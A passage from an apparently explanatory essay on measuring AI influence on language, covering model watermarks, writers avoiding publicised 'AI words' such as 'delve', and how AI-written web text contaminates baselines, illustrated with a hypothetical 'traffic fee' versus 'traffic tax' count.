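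By November 2026, Anthropic listed the related models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as watermarked, so Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's range had risen from 12 points to 47, with a pattern similar to Fable's and no refusals. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. An open model without a watermark had produced a range of 59 points because its choice of word depended on the digit. The change in Sonnet 5 between September and November is therefore much better evidence of a watermark than the size of an effect, which is poor evidence.

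In theory, a watermark can be almost perfectly hidden. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a watermark as undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, however it chooses its prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the leading proposal for such a watermark not yet practical.

However, such a watermark couldn't promote "traffic fee". If it noticeably changed the share of answers containing "fee", an efficient program could calculate that share and distinguish the watermarked model from the original. Steering has to change what readers see, and enough samples would reveal the difference from the original model. But an outside analyst rarely has the original model for comparison, and the difference may be too small to detect in the available text.

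### When writers learn which words to avoid

Publishing a list of suspicious words can change how people use them. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word frequencies in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, two widely read studies identified "intricate", "realm", "pivotal", "meticulous" and other words as signs of ChatGPT. The average frequency of these words began to fall in April. "Significant" and "additionally", which Geng and Trotta had linked to ChatGPT in a less widely cited paper, kept rising. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than human authors do, kept declining.

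Geng and Trotta think the main reason is that writers began to avoid the publicised words while continuing to use chatbots. A common word such as "significant" doesn't raise suspicion, so writers had less reason to remove it. Other researchers had attributed the decline in words such as "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline would have come later if a new model had caused it.

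The timing favours their explanation only slightly, because their data are monthly, the two events were only weeks apart, and avoidance would have had to spread very quickly to show up in April. Changes in the models probably also contributed over the following months, since GPT-4o-mini used "delves" far less than GPT-3.5 did in Juzek and Ward's comparison.

An analyst could separate the two explanations by having versions of each model from different dates revise the same set of old abstracts. If the models add "intricate" as often as before while published abstracts contain it less often, writers are probably removing it or telling chatbots not to use it. If the models add it less often, avoidance isn't needed to explain the fall. The analyst could also compare publicised words with equally overused ones that attracted no attention, since only avoidance should affect the two groups differently.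 Geng and Trotta acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation and suggest using questionnaires to study the cause.

Researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". These words became less common but didn't disappear. A fall in well-known AI words therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI use has fallen.

For the same reason, an analyst monitoring contested terms should keep part of the list private until the analysis is finished. Depositing a dated copy with a third party would let the analyst show later that the terms were picked before the results were seen. Publicity could also affect the use of "traffic fee". If newspapers report that a chatbot prefers the term, opponents of the charge may deliberately say "traffic tax", and later counts will partly measure that reaction.

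### Losing the clean baseline

All these methods need a reference that the suspected influence hasn't affected, and recent web text is becoming less suitable as one. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 490,000 English-language pages for the Pew Research Center, drawing 10,000 at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots of the web made between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and the researchers counted scores of 0.2 or more as signs of AI writing or editing.

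In July 2026, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The 35% figure is less representative because only 10–15% of pages carried a publication date, and those pages weren't a random subset. In the first half of 2026, the share was 9.4% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov. The .gov figure is based on only about five flagged pages out of 669.

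The researchers also counted 27 words and phrases typical of AI, including "delve", "tapestry" and "crucial", in pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

| Period | AI-typical vocabulary per 10,000 words | Em dashes per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 |
| Second half of 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 |
| First half of 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 |
| Second half of 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 |
| First half of 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 |
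| Second half of 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 |

Use of the vocabulary more than doubled, but nearly all of the rise came before mid-2024. It barely changed over the next two years, while the share of .com pages with signs of AI writing rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Em dash use rose mostly from 2025 onwards, so an analyst who tracked only vocabulary would date the change earlier than one who tracked only em dashes. The first vocabulary figure is also a doubtful baseline, since few pages in the early 2023 snapshots could have been published after November 2022.

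The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, which Pew Research Center attributes to misclassified human writing. In a check of 62,370 pages, the same company's commercial detector gave the same classification 96% of the time. But most pages show no signs of AI, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had also chosen the 0.2 threshold to match the commercial detector's results, so the similar totals aren't independent confirmation.

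Contamination of the reference text makes a model's preferences look weaker than they are. If people choose "fee" in 50% of mentions and the chatbot in 90%, the true gap is 40 points. If the chatbot wrote 35% of the mentions in the reference text, "fee" has a 64% share there and the gap appears to be only 26 points. As more AI text enters the reference, the apparent gap shrinks even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

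Removing pages that a detector flags only partly solves the problem. Detectors use word choice as evidence, so filtering may remove human writing that contains "delve" and make the word look rarer among people than it is. Detectors also miss some AI text. When Geng and Trotta ran the detector Binoculars on abstracts from 2018 to 2025, the average score didn't change over time, although word frequencies clearly did. And even a perfect detector would leave in text by people who had picked up a chatbot's vocabulary.

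Archived copies made before November 2022 are the safest reference for written language. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and its capture dates are more reliable than the dates on live pages, which their owners may have edited. But pages behind paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented, so many local newspapers could be missing. An old archive also can't supply a baseline for a name that nobody used then. If the city introduced its charge in 2024, there is no earlier record of people choosing between "traffic fee" and "traffic tax".

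Unscripted speech remains useful for recent years because people can't paste it from a chatbot. If the analyst excludes prepared statements, recordings of residents' comments at council meetings would show whether residents have adopted the chatbot's term. Recent speech isn't free of AI influence, however. For a term without an older record, the closest thing to a clean reference is the speech of residents who don't use chatbots, although they may have picked up "traffic fee" from neighbours who do.
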